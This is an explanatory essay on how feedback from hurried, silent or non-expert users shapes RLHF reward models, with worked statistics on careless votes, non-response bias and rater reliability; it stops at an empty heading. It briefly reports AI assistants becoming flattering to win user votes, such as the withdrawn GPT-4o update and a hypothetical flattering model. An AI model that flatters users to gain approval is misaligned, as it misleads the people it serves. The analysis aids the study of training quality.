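# Training AI assistants on feedback from users with little time, interest or technical knowledge

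## How users' judgements become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI model on people's judgements of what it produces. The companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start with a language model that can do little except continue a piece of text, and first train it on examples of good replies. Then people compare or score its replies, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the assistant is trained further to give replies that the second model scores highly. A rater is anyone whose judgements end up in the data, paid or not.

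Developers turned to human judgement because for many requests nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different AI model. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader can pick a favourite in seconds, which is far easier than writing a better one.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from game playing and robotics in 2017, through text summaries in 2020, to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. InstructGPT's recipe set the pattern for the early assistants. It began with training on example replies, then added a model of human preferences, and then used reinforcement learning. A year later, Casper and colleagues surveyed the open problems of RLHF and found that many arise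 in the human judgements, before any machine learning begins. Training has changed a good deal since then, but the calculation that turns a preference into a number has hardly changed.

### One judgement, followed through

Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives an example in which someone asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Answer B is a vague statement about light, the atmosphere and physics. The rater picks A, which adds a record to the training data containing the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The record doesn't include how long the rater looked or whether they know any physics.

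Developers collect many such records and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model with an extra layer on the end that outputs a single number, the score r, for any answer to any question. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength, a positive number, and takes the chance that a judge prefers A to be A's share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the formula becomes:

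P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The further A's score is above B's, the closer the chance of choosing A gets to 100%. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the chance, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own.

The formula can account for disagreement among raters only by fitting a small gap between the two answers' scores. A 60 to 40 split produces the same small gap whether the answers are almost equally good or most of the raters were not reading. This is one case where it matters that the formula is, as Lambert says, a useful approximation and not a law of nature.

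For each record, the reward model's current scores imply a probability of the choice the rater made, and training adjusts the model to raise that probability (formally, to lower its negative logarithm, −log P). The less probable the choice, the stronger the adjustment. If the model puts A ahead of B by 2, it predicts an 88% chance that the rater will choose A. A vote for A then pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.12, which is 1 minus 0.88, while a vote for B pushes the other way with a force of 0.88, about seven times as hard. Developers want this stronger correction when the model is wrong and the rater is right, but a rater's mistake gets the same extra weight.

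Some rating screens also ask how much better the preferred answer is. Anthropic's early screens for Claude had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference usually counts as much as a strong one. Meta tried to keep the extra information for Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger, but dropped the idea for Llama 3 because the gains were shrinking.

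With the reward model in hand, developers return to the assistant. It writes answers to a large stock of questions, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The quantity to maximise is:

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y is the assistant's answer and E[r(x, y)] is the average score. The KL term measures how far the assistant's behaviour (π) has drifted from its behaviour at the start (π_ref), and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer, and its scores are unreliable for kinds that no rater judged.

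Meta had this problem with a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model, trained mainly on comparisons made by hired, trained annotators. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in live use, the amount of chatting per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a figure above 65% as a warning.

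The vote about the sky also affects how the reward model scores answers on other subjects. The model generalises from whatever tended to separate chosen answers from rejected ones, which might be accuracy, length or technical vocabulary. Nie and colleagues filter their pairs by differences in length and number of emojis so that the model does not treat either as a sign of quality.

### A thumbs-up has no rival answer

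The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between the scores of two answers, one of which the user preferred. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so there is no second score to subtract. Instead, developers generally train a model to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a training reward from the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can give an answer by holding a finger on it. The researchers labelled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, and trained a model to estimate the probability of a heart. Because only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, they added extra answers with hearts to the training set, so that these made up 10% of its million examples.

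A zero can come from a user who disliked the answer, one who liked it and moved on, or one who never discovered that they could react by holding a finger on the message. When users send one heart per thousand messages, nearly all the zeros are just missing feedback, but the model learns from them as if they were judgements. Han and colleagues noticed that, as a result, their model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, since few people send a heart after being refused.

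Comparisons also cancel out anything that raises both scores equally, because both answers respond to the same question from the same person in the same mood. A single reaction lacks this correction. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye, so the predicted probability of a heart depends on the occasion as well as the answer. The team gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness model, fitted to annotators' comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, and 0.3 to a safety model, then added hearts at 0.1 in one version of the assistant and 0.3 in another. OpenAI also included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a reward for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew because the model was too flattering.

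Lambert points to Kahneman-Tversky Optimization as an alternative to predicting the event. This 2024 method trains an assistant on unpaired thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

Hearts and thumbs are explicit feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) defines this as feedback that a person gives consciously and that a reward model can use directly. Implicit feedback is what people convey without meaning it as a rating, which in a chat they do by rephrasing the question, correcting the assistant or leaving. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Han and colleagues call their hearts implicit, although users press them deliberately.

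Nie and colleagues tried both explicit and implicit signals. The explicit signals were a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. The implicit signal was whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. The team trained a yes-or-no classifier for each signal. They found only the thumbs-up and the further message reliable enough to use, and selected example answers for training with them. Annotators' comparisons remained the main reward because users' signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

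A further message is ambiguous. A user may send one because the chat is fun or because the assistant missed the point and has to be told again, and either way the message counts as a yes.

### Hired raters, volunteers and ordinary users

Hired raters judge conversations as a job, usually through a specialist vendor and under detailed instructions. Those for InstructGPT included pages on how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert describes a typical contract as costing around $500,000, with the buyer throwing out much of the first batches while both sides work out what they want. Volunteers also rate answers, most famously on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer or call a tie.

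User feedback means judgements that ordinary users make while using the assistant for their own purposes. Rating answers interrupts what they came to do. ChatGPT sometimes shows them two answers side by side and asks them to choose one, but usually they see only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which they can ignore.

Users have an advantage over any contractor because they know what they wanted. Han and colleagues use this to argue against relying on hired annotators, whose guidelines reflect the priorities of the researchers who wrote them. A hired rater can follow the guidelines perfectly and still prefer an answer that the person who asked would have found useless. Lambert lists as open questions whether judgements that people make at work carry over to end users, and how much paid raters differ from volunteers. Most controlled experiments on rating have used hired people, so applying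 their results to users requires some caution.

### Silence, haste and ignorance

Few users vote on the assistant's answers. Someone who asks what can replace buttermilk in a pancake recipe may get a good answer and close the app without voting. If silent users resembled voters, the missing votes would only make the dataset smaller. But some kinds of users may vote more often than others, for instance if annoyed people vote more than contented ones. The reward model then learns the tastes of those who vote, a problem statisticians call non-response bias.

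Those who do take part often spend little effort on it. A commuter asks for a week's itinerary in Portugal, and two long versions appear side by side with a request to choose. The commuter taps the left one to make the request go away. This is a careless vote, close to a coin toss, and it enters the data in the same form as the choice of someone who read both plans to the end. Coin tosses favour no answer in particular. They drag every split towards 50 to 50, which shrinks the gaps between scores. (If hurried people mostly tap the left one, and the better plan is not equally often on the left, that is worse than a coin toss.)

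Many raters cannot tell whether an answer is right. For example, a person who does not program asks for a script to back up family photos. The script runs and prints a cheerful message, so the person gives it a sincere thumbs-up, but the script silently skips any photo that shares a file name with another. More time or goodwill would not have changed that vote, and the next hundred non-programmers would probably vote the same way, because they would see the same cheerful message. When raters err in the same direction, the error is systematic, and collecting more votes makes a reward model more confident in it.

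One person can easily show a lack of time, interest and technical knowledge in the same afternoon. It is still useful to treat these limits separately, because a remedy for one may not help with another, or may make it worse. A more prominent feedback button should bring in more votes, but some of the new ones will come from people who just want the button gone. Paying raters may make them more attentive, but it does not teach a non-programmer to read code.

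### What human votes still decide in 2026

Developers have relied less on human judgement since InstructGPT, and programs have largely replaced it where they can check the answer. In mathematics the program compares the result with a known solution, and in coding it runs tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable whenever possible, because a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and has fewer exploitable weaknesses than a learned reward model. Developers can also produce comparisons without a rater. In one of Lambert's examples, they request a description of the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without it. A few lines of code check which answer follows the instruction, and that answer becomes the chosen one.

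Open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to measure with such checks, as *What Broke & Why* acknowledges. Human votes and AI judges are the competing alternatives. In a common arrangement, an AI model grades the answer on each of a list of written criteria, and the grades are combined into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes a drawback, which is that this depends strongly on how good the judge is. Systems that combine an AI judge's opinion with checks by code are also common, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists several.

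People are still part of the process, though. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) says that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks, and that the training as a whole aims at the values in a written constitution. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and says that the company trains AI models on users' chats with its Gemini apps. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out, and vendors and experienced professionals also create data for it.

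Neither Google nor OpenAI discloses in these summaries how much a user's thumbs-up counts towards the reward, or whether it counts at all. Meta has published far more detail, but about a general chatbot and a set of social characters, where charm matters more than it does in answering tax questions. Human votes probably matter most for answers that no program can check, which include a lot of medical, legal and practical advice that the person asking cannot judge.

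## What statistical theory predicts about careless, missing and uninformed votes

Careless votes make people's preferences harder to detect, but a developer can often make up for them by collecting more votes. More votes do not help when voters differ from the people who don't vote, or when most voters make the same mistake.

### Careless votes

Suppose that 70% of the people who read two answers properly prefer answer A, but some voters pick at random without reading. If p is A's share among attentive voters and c is the share of votes that are careless, then:

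A's share of all votes = (1 − c)p + c/2

With p = 0.7 and c = 0.3, attentive people who prefer A cast 49% of all votes, and careless votes cast at random add another 15%, for a total of 64%. A still wins, but its lead is harder to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 47 votes if everyone is attentive and about 98 if 30% are careless. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − c)², so compared with a fully attentive group, it is about four times as high when half the votes are careless and a hundred times as high when 90% are.

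A reward model fitted to these votes also learns smaller gaps between answers' scores. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.85. If 30% of votes are careless, the preference falls to 64% and the gap to 0.58. The gap shrinks most for strong preferences. If 95% of attentive people reject an answer because of a dangerous error, the gap should be 2.94, but 30% careless votes reduce it to 1.48. Even if every attentive voter rejected the answer, the gap would reach only 1.73, so the reward model's scores do not clearly separate bad answers from terrible ones.

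As long as carelessness is equally common on every question, the answer that attentive people prefer stays ahead. A developer who knows c can calculate p. The smaller gaps make the assistant change less in training, because the rewards shrink while the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour stays the same. Lowering the penalty roughly compensates for this.

Noise matters more once training selects for high scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead, because training steers the assistant towards answers that the model overrates. If a hundred equally good answers each face an equally good rival in 100 votes, they should average 50 votes each, but the luckiest will get about 62. A better answer, which attentive people prefer by 60 to 40, gets 57 on average when 30% of votes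 are careless. Training may then favour the lucky answer over the better one.

Carelessness probably varies by question, since comparing two long answers about tax law takes more work than picking the funnier of two jokes. In the following example, model A is better at hard questions, model B is better at easy ones, and users ask as many hard questions as easy ones.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
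|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive voters who prefer A | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Careless votes | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Votes for A | 41% | 56% | 48.5% |

B wins even though A should. A still wins on the hard questions, but only 30% of the votes there are attentive, compared with 90% on the easy ones, so the easy questions have three times as much influence on the result. Collecting more votes in the same way only makes B's victory look more certain.

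The same thing can happen to the weights a reward model gives to different qualities. Suppose 80% of attentive people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one on hard questions, and 65% prefer a friendly answer to a curt one on easy questions. Correctness should then add 1.39 points to an answer's score and friendliness 0.62. With the careless votes in the table, correctness adds only 0.36 and friendliness 0.55. If the reward model sums the two, it scores a friendly wrong answer above a curt correct one, although the attentive people's preferences imply that they would choose the correct answer 68% of the time.

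### Missing votes

Now suppose that everyone who votes is honest and attentive, but few people vote. Model A satisfies 80% of its users and model B satisfies 75%. Dissatisfied users of either model vote 5% of the time. Satisfied users of A vote 1% of the time, but B flatters people, so its satisfied users vote 2% of the time. With 10,000 users each, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
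| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 150 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 | 125 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of votes | 44.4% | 54.5% |

The worse model wins by about 10 points. With ten million users each, the percentages would be the same and the margin of error would be close to zero, so the developer would be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The reversal happens because B's satisfied users vote twice as often as A's. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down equals the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users, multiplied by the ratio of their voting rates. For A this is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, and for B it is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2. If only 1% of B's satisfied users voted, as with A, B would get 37.5% thumbs-up. Both models would then look much worse than they are, but A would correctly rank above B. B ranks higher if more than 1.33% of its satisfied users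 vote. A reward trained on thumbs can therefore favour a style that gets more satisfied users to vote, even if it satisfies fewer users.

Dissatisfied users do not always vote more often than satisfied ones. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the quality of AI answers from rare votes, assumes they do. But *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found signs of the opposite in a customer chat service. The study trained a model to predict ratings from the chats, applied it to customers who had not left a rating, and concluded that most of them were probably dissatisfied. A developer therefore cannot correct the votes by subtracting a standard amount of dissatisfaction.

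### Weighting votes by the chance of voting

If a developer knew how likely each kind of user was to vote, they could correct for the users who don't vote by dividing each vote by the probability that it was cast. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. One in 100 of A's satisfied users votes, as does one in 20 of its dissatisfied users, so each thumbs-up counts as 100 people and each thumbs-down as 20. A's votes then represent 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users, which gives the correct 80%. Each thumbs-up for B counts as 50 people, and B gets its correct 75%.

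Nobody knows which of the users who didn't vote were satisfied. The developer can see that 1.8% of A's users voted, but giving every vote the same weight of 1/0.018 leaves A at 44%. The method requires separate voting rates for the satisfied and dissatisfied users of each model.

In practice, developers predict each user's chance of voting from information they have about all users. *USM* (2024) describes a video recommendation service that surveys users on whether they liked a video. A model predicts how likely each user is to reply, using demographic information and, above all, how often that user has replied before. The service then gives more weight to replies from users who were unlikely to reply. This corrects for differences between habitual survey-takers and everyone else, but only if, among users who look alike in the data, those who reply are as satisfied on average as those who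 do not. It does not correct for the bias from people who reply only when something has annoyed them.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* groups conversations by topic instead. Suppose half of all conversations are friendly chat, with 90% of users satisfied, and half are about taxes, with 60% satisfied, so that true satisfaction is 75%. If people vote four times as often in friendly chats, 84% of votes will be positive. Calculating satisfaction separately for each topic and then averaging by the topics' true shares gives 75%. This again assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to vote. Dissatisfied people can still vote more overall, but only because some topics both disappoint more people and attract more votes. The estimate will still be wrong if people who get bad tax advice vote more than those who get good advice.

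Behaviour that developers record automatically has a similar problem. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the example of copying an answer. In their model, users copy an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy it. People often copy a useful fact but rarely copy a line from a chat, however much they enjoyed it. The researchers therefore train two estimators together, one for whether the user liked the answer and another for whether the user tends to act. They prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of liking and acting are correct for each observation.

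That is a demanding condition, because the data show only how often users both like an answer and act on it. If users copy 2% of answers of some kind, they might like 80% and copy one in 40 of those, or like 40% and copy one in 20. The copy rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so the method depends on assumptions about how liking and acting each vary between kinds of answer. Wang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, but they tested the method by hiding labels in existing rating datasets by their own rule, not on the behaviour of real users.

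Weighting also cannot represent a group that never votes, and it becomes unstable when votes are very rare, since one accidental tap from a group that votes 0.1% of the time counts as a thousand people. The most dependable solution is to choose users at random and get nearly all of them to answer, though getting that many answers is hard. In the example, about 1,100 complete answers per model would give an 80% chance of detecting that A is better, which millions of volunteered votes could not do.

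### Uninformed votes

Voters may be attentive and representative and still not know which answer is right. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and each is more likely than not to be right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. Adding voters has the opposite effect if each is more likely to be wrong.

| Number of raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 45% of the time |
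|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | under 0.1% |

Someone who knows nothing about a subject and guesses between two answers will be right half the time. People do worse than that only when something misleads them, such as a wrong answer that sounds more confident than the right one, or the faulty backup script's cheerful message.

Most raters can be wrong on some kinds of question even when their average accuracy is good. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, because the wrong answer looks better. Their average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote among 101 of them will be right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so it will be right about 80% of the time overall. Adding another thousand raters will not improve on that.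 On the misleading questions, 80% of the votes favor the wrong answer, and a reward model trained on them learns that preference as strongly as it would a correct preference of the same size.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

Developers normally count everyone's vote equally when they train a reward model. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues note that three well-known RLHF projects treated all ratings as if they came from one person, even though raters and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of them. If some raters are better than others, a developer could give the better raters' votes more weight.

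In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' reliability when nobody knows the right answers. In outline, it treats the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct and measures how often each rater departs from it. It then recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable raters, re-estimates everyone's reliability, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It keeps a separate error rate for each possible right answer, since a rater may catch most bad responses but also reject many good ones. In the simplest case, a yes-or-no question with symmetrical errors, the best weight for a rater with accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better rater can outvote five of the weaker ones but not six.

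The method works because agreement between raters contains information about their accuracy. Take three raters who answer the same yes-or-no questions and are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. If they err independently, the first two agree 66% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the last two 54%. To work backwards from these agreement rates, let x = 2a − 1, where a is a rater's accuracy, so that x is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two raters agree with probability (1 + x₁x₂)/2, so the products of the x values for the three pairs are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Then x₁ = √(0.32 × 0.16/0.08) = 0.8, so the first rater is right 90% of the time. The other two accuracies follow the same way.

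Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree requires at least three raters with some skill who judge the same questions and make independent errors. The calculation also has two solutions, because raters who are right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as raters who are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. To choose between them, the developer has to assume that raters are generally better than chance, which they may not be when the questions are too hard for them.

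Estimates like these can also be too low for people with sound judgement but unusual tastes. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated reliability may correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, so a system that relies on it could end up rarely asking some groups for feedback.

### Expertise and the choice of whom to ask

A doctor may be an excellent judge of medical answers and no better than a coin at judging code. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, call the difficulty of learning from such people the expertise problem, because the reliability of a vote depends on both the rater and the question. They add a reliability b to the Bradley-Terry formula:

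P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(r_A − r_B)))

A rater with b = 0 picks at random, and one with a very high b almost always picks the better answer. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let b vary with the question and simulated four specialists, who compared short clips of two simulated machines, one learning to balance a pole and the other to walk. When the system chose a specialist at random for each comparison, it earned an average reward of 396 on balancing and 259 on walking. When it always asked the best specialist, the rewards rose to 756 and 890. The balancing results varied widely across only five runs, but the improvement in walking is clear. But the program was given each specialist's exact reliability on every comparison, which nobody knows for real people.

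The most reliable rater is not always the best one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, show that raters' mistakes can reveal how much better one option is. A perfect rater always picks the better answer, however small the gap. A less reliable rater, with b = 1, picks it 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 99% of the time when the gap is 5. In simulations with 21 raters, the program did best by asking reliable raters at first, to learn which option was better, and less reliable ones later, to learn by how much. Careless votes are still not useful, because people who don't read the answers are just as likely to pick the worse one when the gap is huge as when it is tiny. Barnett and colleagues assume that the program knows every rater's reliability and that no rater is systematically biased.

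Freedman and colleagues also consider when to ask at all, since asking takes time or money. In one of their simulations, a program recommends conferences to a student and can pause to ask one of three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. One professor answers at random, another almost at random, and the third is highly accurate. Over a thousand steps, a program that chose when and whom to ask earned more than programs that collected all their feedback at the start, as most developers do. Picking the professor at random made the results much worse. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes choosing the questions too, by repeatedly selecting the pair of conversation and rater expected to add the most information.

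These methods need estimates of b. Freedman and colleagues show how to get them by giving different raters the same pair of options. If one rater picks the better option 73% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time, the formula implies that the first is about twice as reliable. The developer must know which option is better, and the estimates are only relative unless the developer also knows how much better it is.

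### Learning reliability during training

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while training a language model to choose among fixed labels, such as "toxic", "neutral" and "healthy". They treat each rater's label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = e × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − e)/K

Here e is the rater's estimated expertise, from 0 to 1, and K is the number of possible labels. Training adjusts the model and every rater's e together. If a rater's labels often conflict with what the model has learned from the other raters, that rater's e falls and their labels have less influence. Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels for each item, but REALM can work with one label per item, because the model connects similar items that different people have labelled.

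The researchers tested REALM on labels from hired crowd workers, who judged whether Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack. With one label per comment, a model trained in the ordinary way was right 84.7% of the time, and one trained with REALM was right 92.4% of the time. With all the labels, majority voting reached 84.9%, Dawid and Skene's method 91.6% and REALM 93.5%. The researchers kept only the 150 workers who agreed most with the known answers and the 150 who agreed least, so quality varied more than in a normal crowd. On a dataset about emotions, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

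REALM assigns labels to text and does not learn from preferences between free-form answers, so its tests do not cover rewards for chatbots. It also has trouble estimating expertise when there are only two options, as in most preference data. In one such test with simulated raters, it gave a rater who was right 90% of the time an expertise of only 0.28, although the trained model still did well.

Sophisticated methods of combining votes may have little advantage over averaging when the votes are simple. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand about social attitudes and tried to predict the spread of opinion in a larger group. On a yes-or-no scale, a trained model did barely better than simple averaging. On a five-point scale, it needed about 44% fewer people to match averaging. The questions were matters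 of opinion, so the result doesn't show whether such methods can weed out people who are wrong, but it suggests that a bare thumbs-up discards information that a better method could have used.

### When raters share an error

Methods that estimate raters' reliability from how often they agree fail when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose an expert programmer who is right 90% of the time judges scripts alongside two beginners. The beginners are right 60% of the time and always give the same verdict, because the same cheerful messages mislead them. They agree with each other 100% of the time and with the expert 58% of the time. From these figures, the three-rater calculation above would estimate that the beginners are 100% accurate and the expert 58% accurate, so the method would discard the only good votes.

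Ghiasvand and colleagues saw a collapse of this kind in a simulation with one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. On a multiple-choice test with four options, ordinary training on all the labels gave 44.9% accuracy and majority voting gave 43.0%. Dawid and Skene's method gave 19.4%, which is worse than guessing, because the bad raters dominated its estimate of the correct answers. REALM reached 56.6%, probably because it starts from a language model that can already answer some of the questions correctly, which has the effect of adding another rater.

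REALM also remained effective when raters who erred tended to pick the same wrong option. But each simulated rater was equally accurate on every question within a test, so there were no questions that almost everyone got wrong. On such questions, the model would have to answer correctly despite its raters' votes, and reliability scores could not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires information from outside the votes, such as a test that runs the code, an expert's verdict, or golden questions mixed in with the others.

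These methods need several people to judge the same answers, which ordinary users rarely do. Most vote on answers to private questions that nobody else will judge, and they seldom vote. Meta's researchers found a rate of one heart per thousand messages, at which even a heavy user leaves only a handful of votes. Hired raters may judge hundreds of answers, and a developer can show the same answers to several of them, so their reliability is much easier to estimate.

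## Simulations and re-analyses of existing rating data

Researchers who study recorded votes seldom know which votes were careless or mistaken. Some look for raters who contradict themselves. Others deliberately add errors to a dataset and measure what changes, or replace the users with AI models that rate answers by set rules.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Someone who scores the same answer twice should give it about the same score, but few datasets show whether people do, because raters seldom see anything twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) re-analysed two datasets that come close to showing this. In PRISM, people scored AI models' answers in conversations. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States scored how harmful requests to an AI were, without seeing any answers. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points.

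The researchers converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1. They paired prompts rated by the same person if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, or 0.7 in *PluriHarms*, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

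By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in *PluriHarms* (35.7%) were inconsistent. The researchers also calculated the rate for each rater, and the median was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in *PluriHarms*. They conclude that inconsistency is routine and that a few unreliable people do not account for it.

Both medians probably overstate the problem. In PRISM, a median of 56.4% fits an overall rate of 19.9% only if a minority of very consistent raters supplied most of the pairs. The median is much closer to the 54.9% that the researchers found in a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, so it may describe that pool instead. Also, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers, and people can score different answers differently without contradicting themselves.

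The other dataset supplied only seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs were the same request in different words, and that the other four each contained one worse request, such as one for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater had scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a careful rater should. The three equivalent pairs are a better test of consistency. In those pairs, 29% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

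Both wordings in one of these pairs asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave the first wording 100 for harm and the second 0. Across everyone who rated both, the second scored 15 points lower on average. Random mistakes would have left the two averages about equal, so this looks like a systematic error, a shared reaction to the wording.

### No opinion, or no attention?

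Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the AI model were all the same, which left 44 cases. In one, a user wrote "Hello" and the AI replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An accurate answer about whether one can bury a geocache, the hidden box in a treasure-hunting game, received scores of 89 and 15.

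The researchers sorted the cases by hand and classed 25 as "non-attitudes", in which the rater had no real opinion and gave a score because the task required one. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, such as a score of 91 for an answer that only repeated what the user had said. The last case was a genuine but unsettled opinion.

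Forty-four cases are too few for reliable percentages. They are all contradictions, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The sorting also partly reflects the researchers' assumptions. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they classed all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that inattention does not fully explain why raters are inconsistent. They report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that inconsistency depends on the wording and type of content.

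This is a good argument against blaming a few careless people, but it doesn't rule out brief lapses by people who are usually careful. Raters may well pay less attention to "Hello" than to a question about politics, in which case inattention would also depend on content. The distinction makes little difference to what a reward model learns, because it trains on the 10 either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because more time or better pay might help a distracted rater but cannot give someone an opinion about a greeting.

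Developers could not easily have screened these raters out in advance, because age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in how consistent raters were.

### Harm verdicts that change after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters' errors did not cancel out in the *PluriHarms* data. They grouped the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of that rater's scores. Raters counted as consistent if the ratio of the first to the second was well below 1. The more consistent half of raters scored requests 13.2 points higher for harm than the other half did. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore made the group's judgements stricter, and the researchers report that it changed the majority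 verdict for 18.6% of requests.

That figure comes from a simulation with small panels. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and called it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%. If the percentage combines both counts, filtering out the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

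The stricter verdicts are not necessarily better. Requests within a theme differ in severity, so a rater who scores mild ones 30 and severe ones 90 can look less consistent than one who scores everything 90. Filtering might therefore remove some of the most discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

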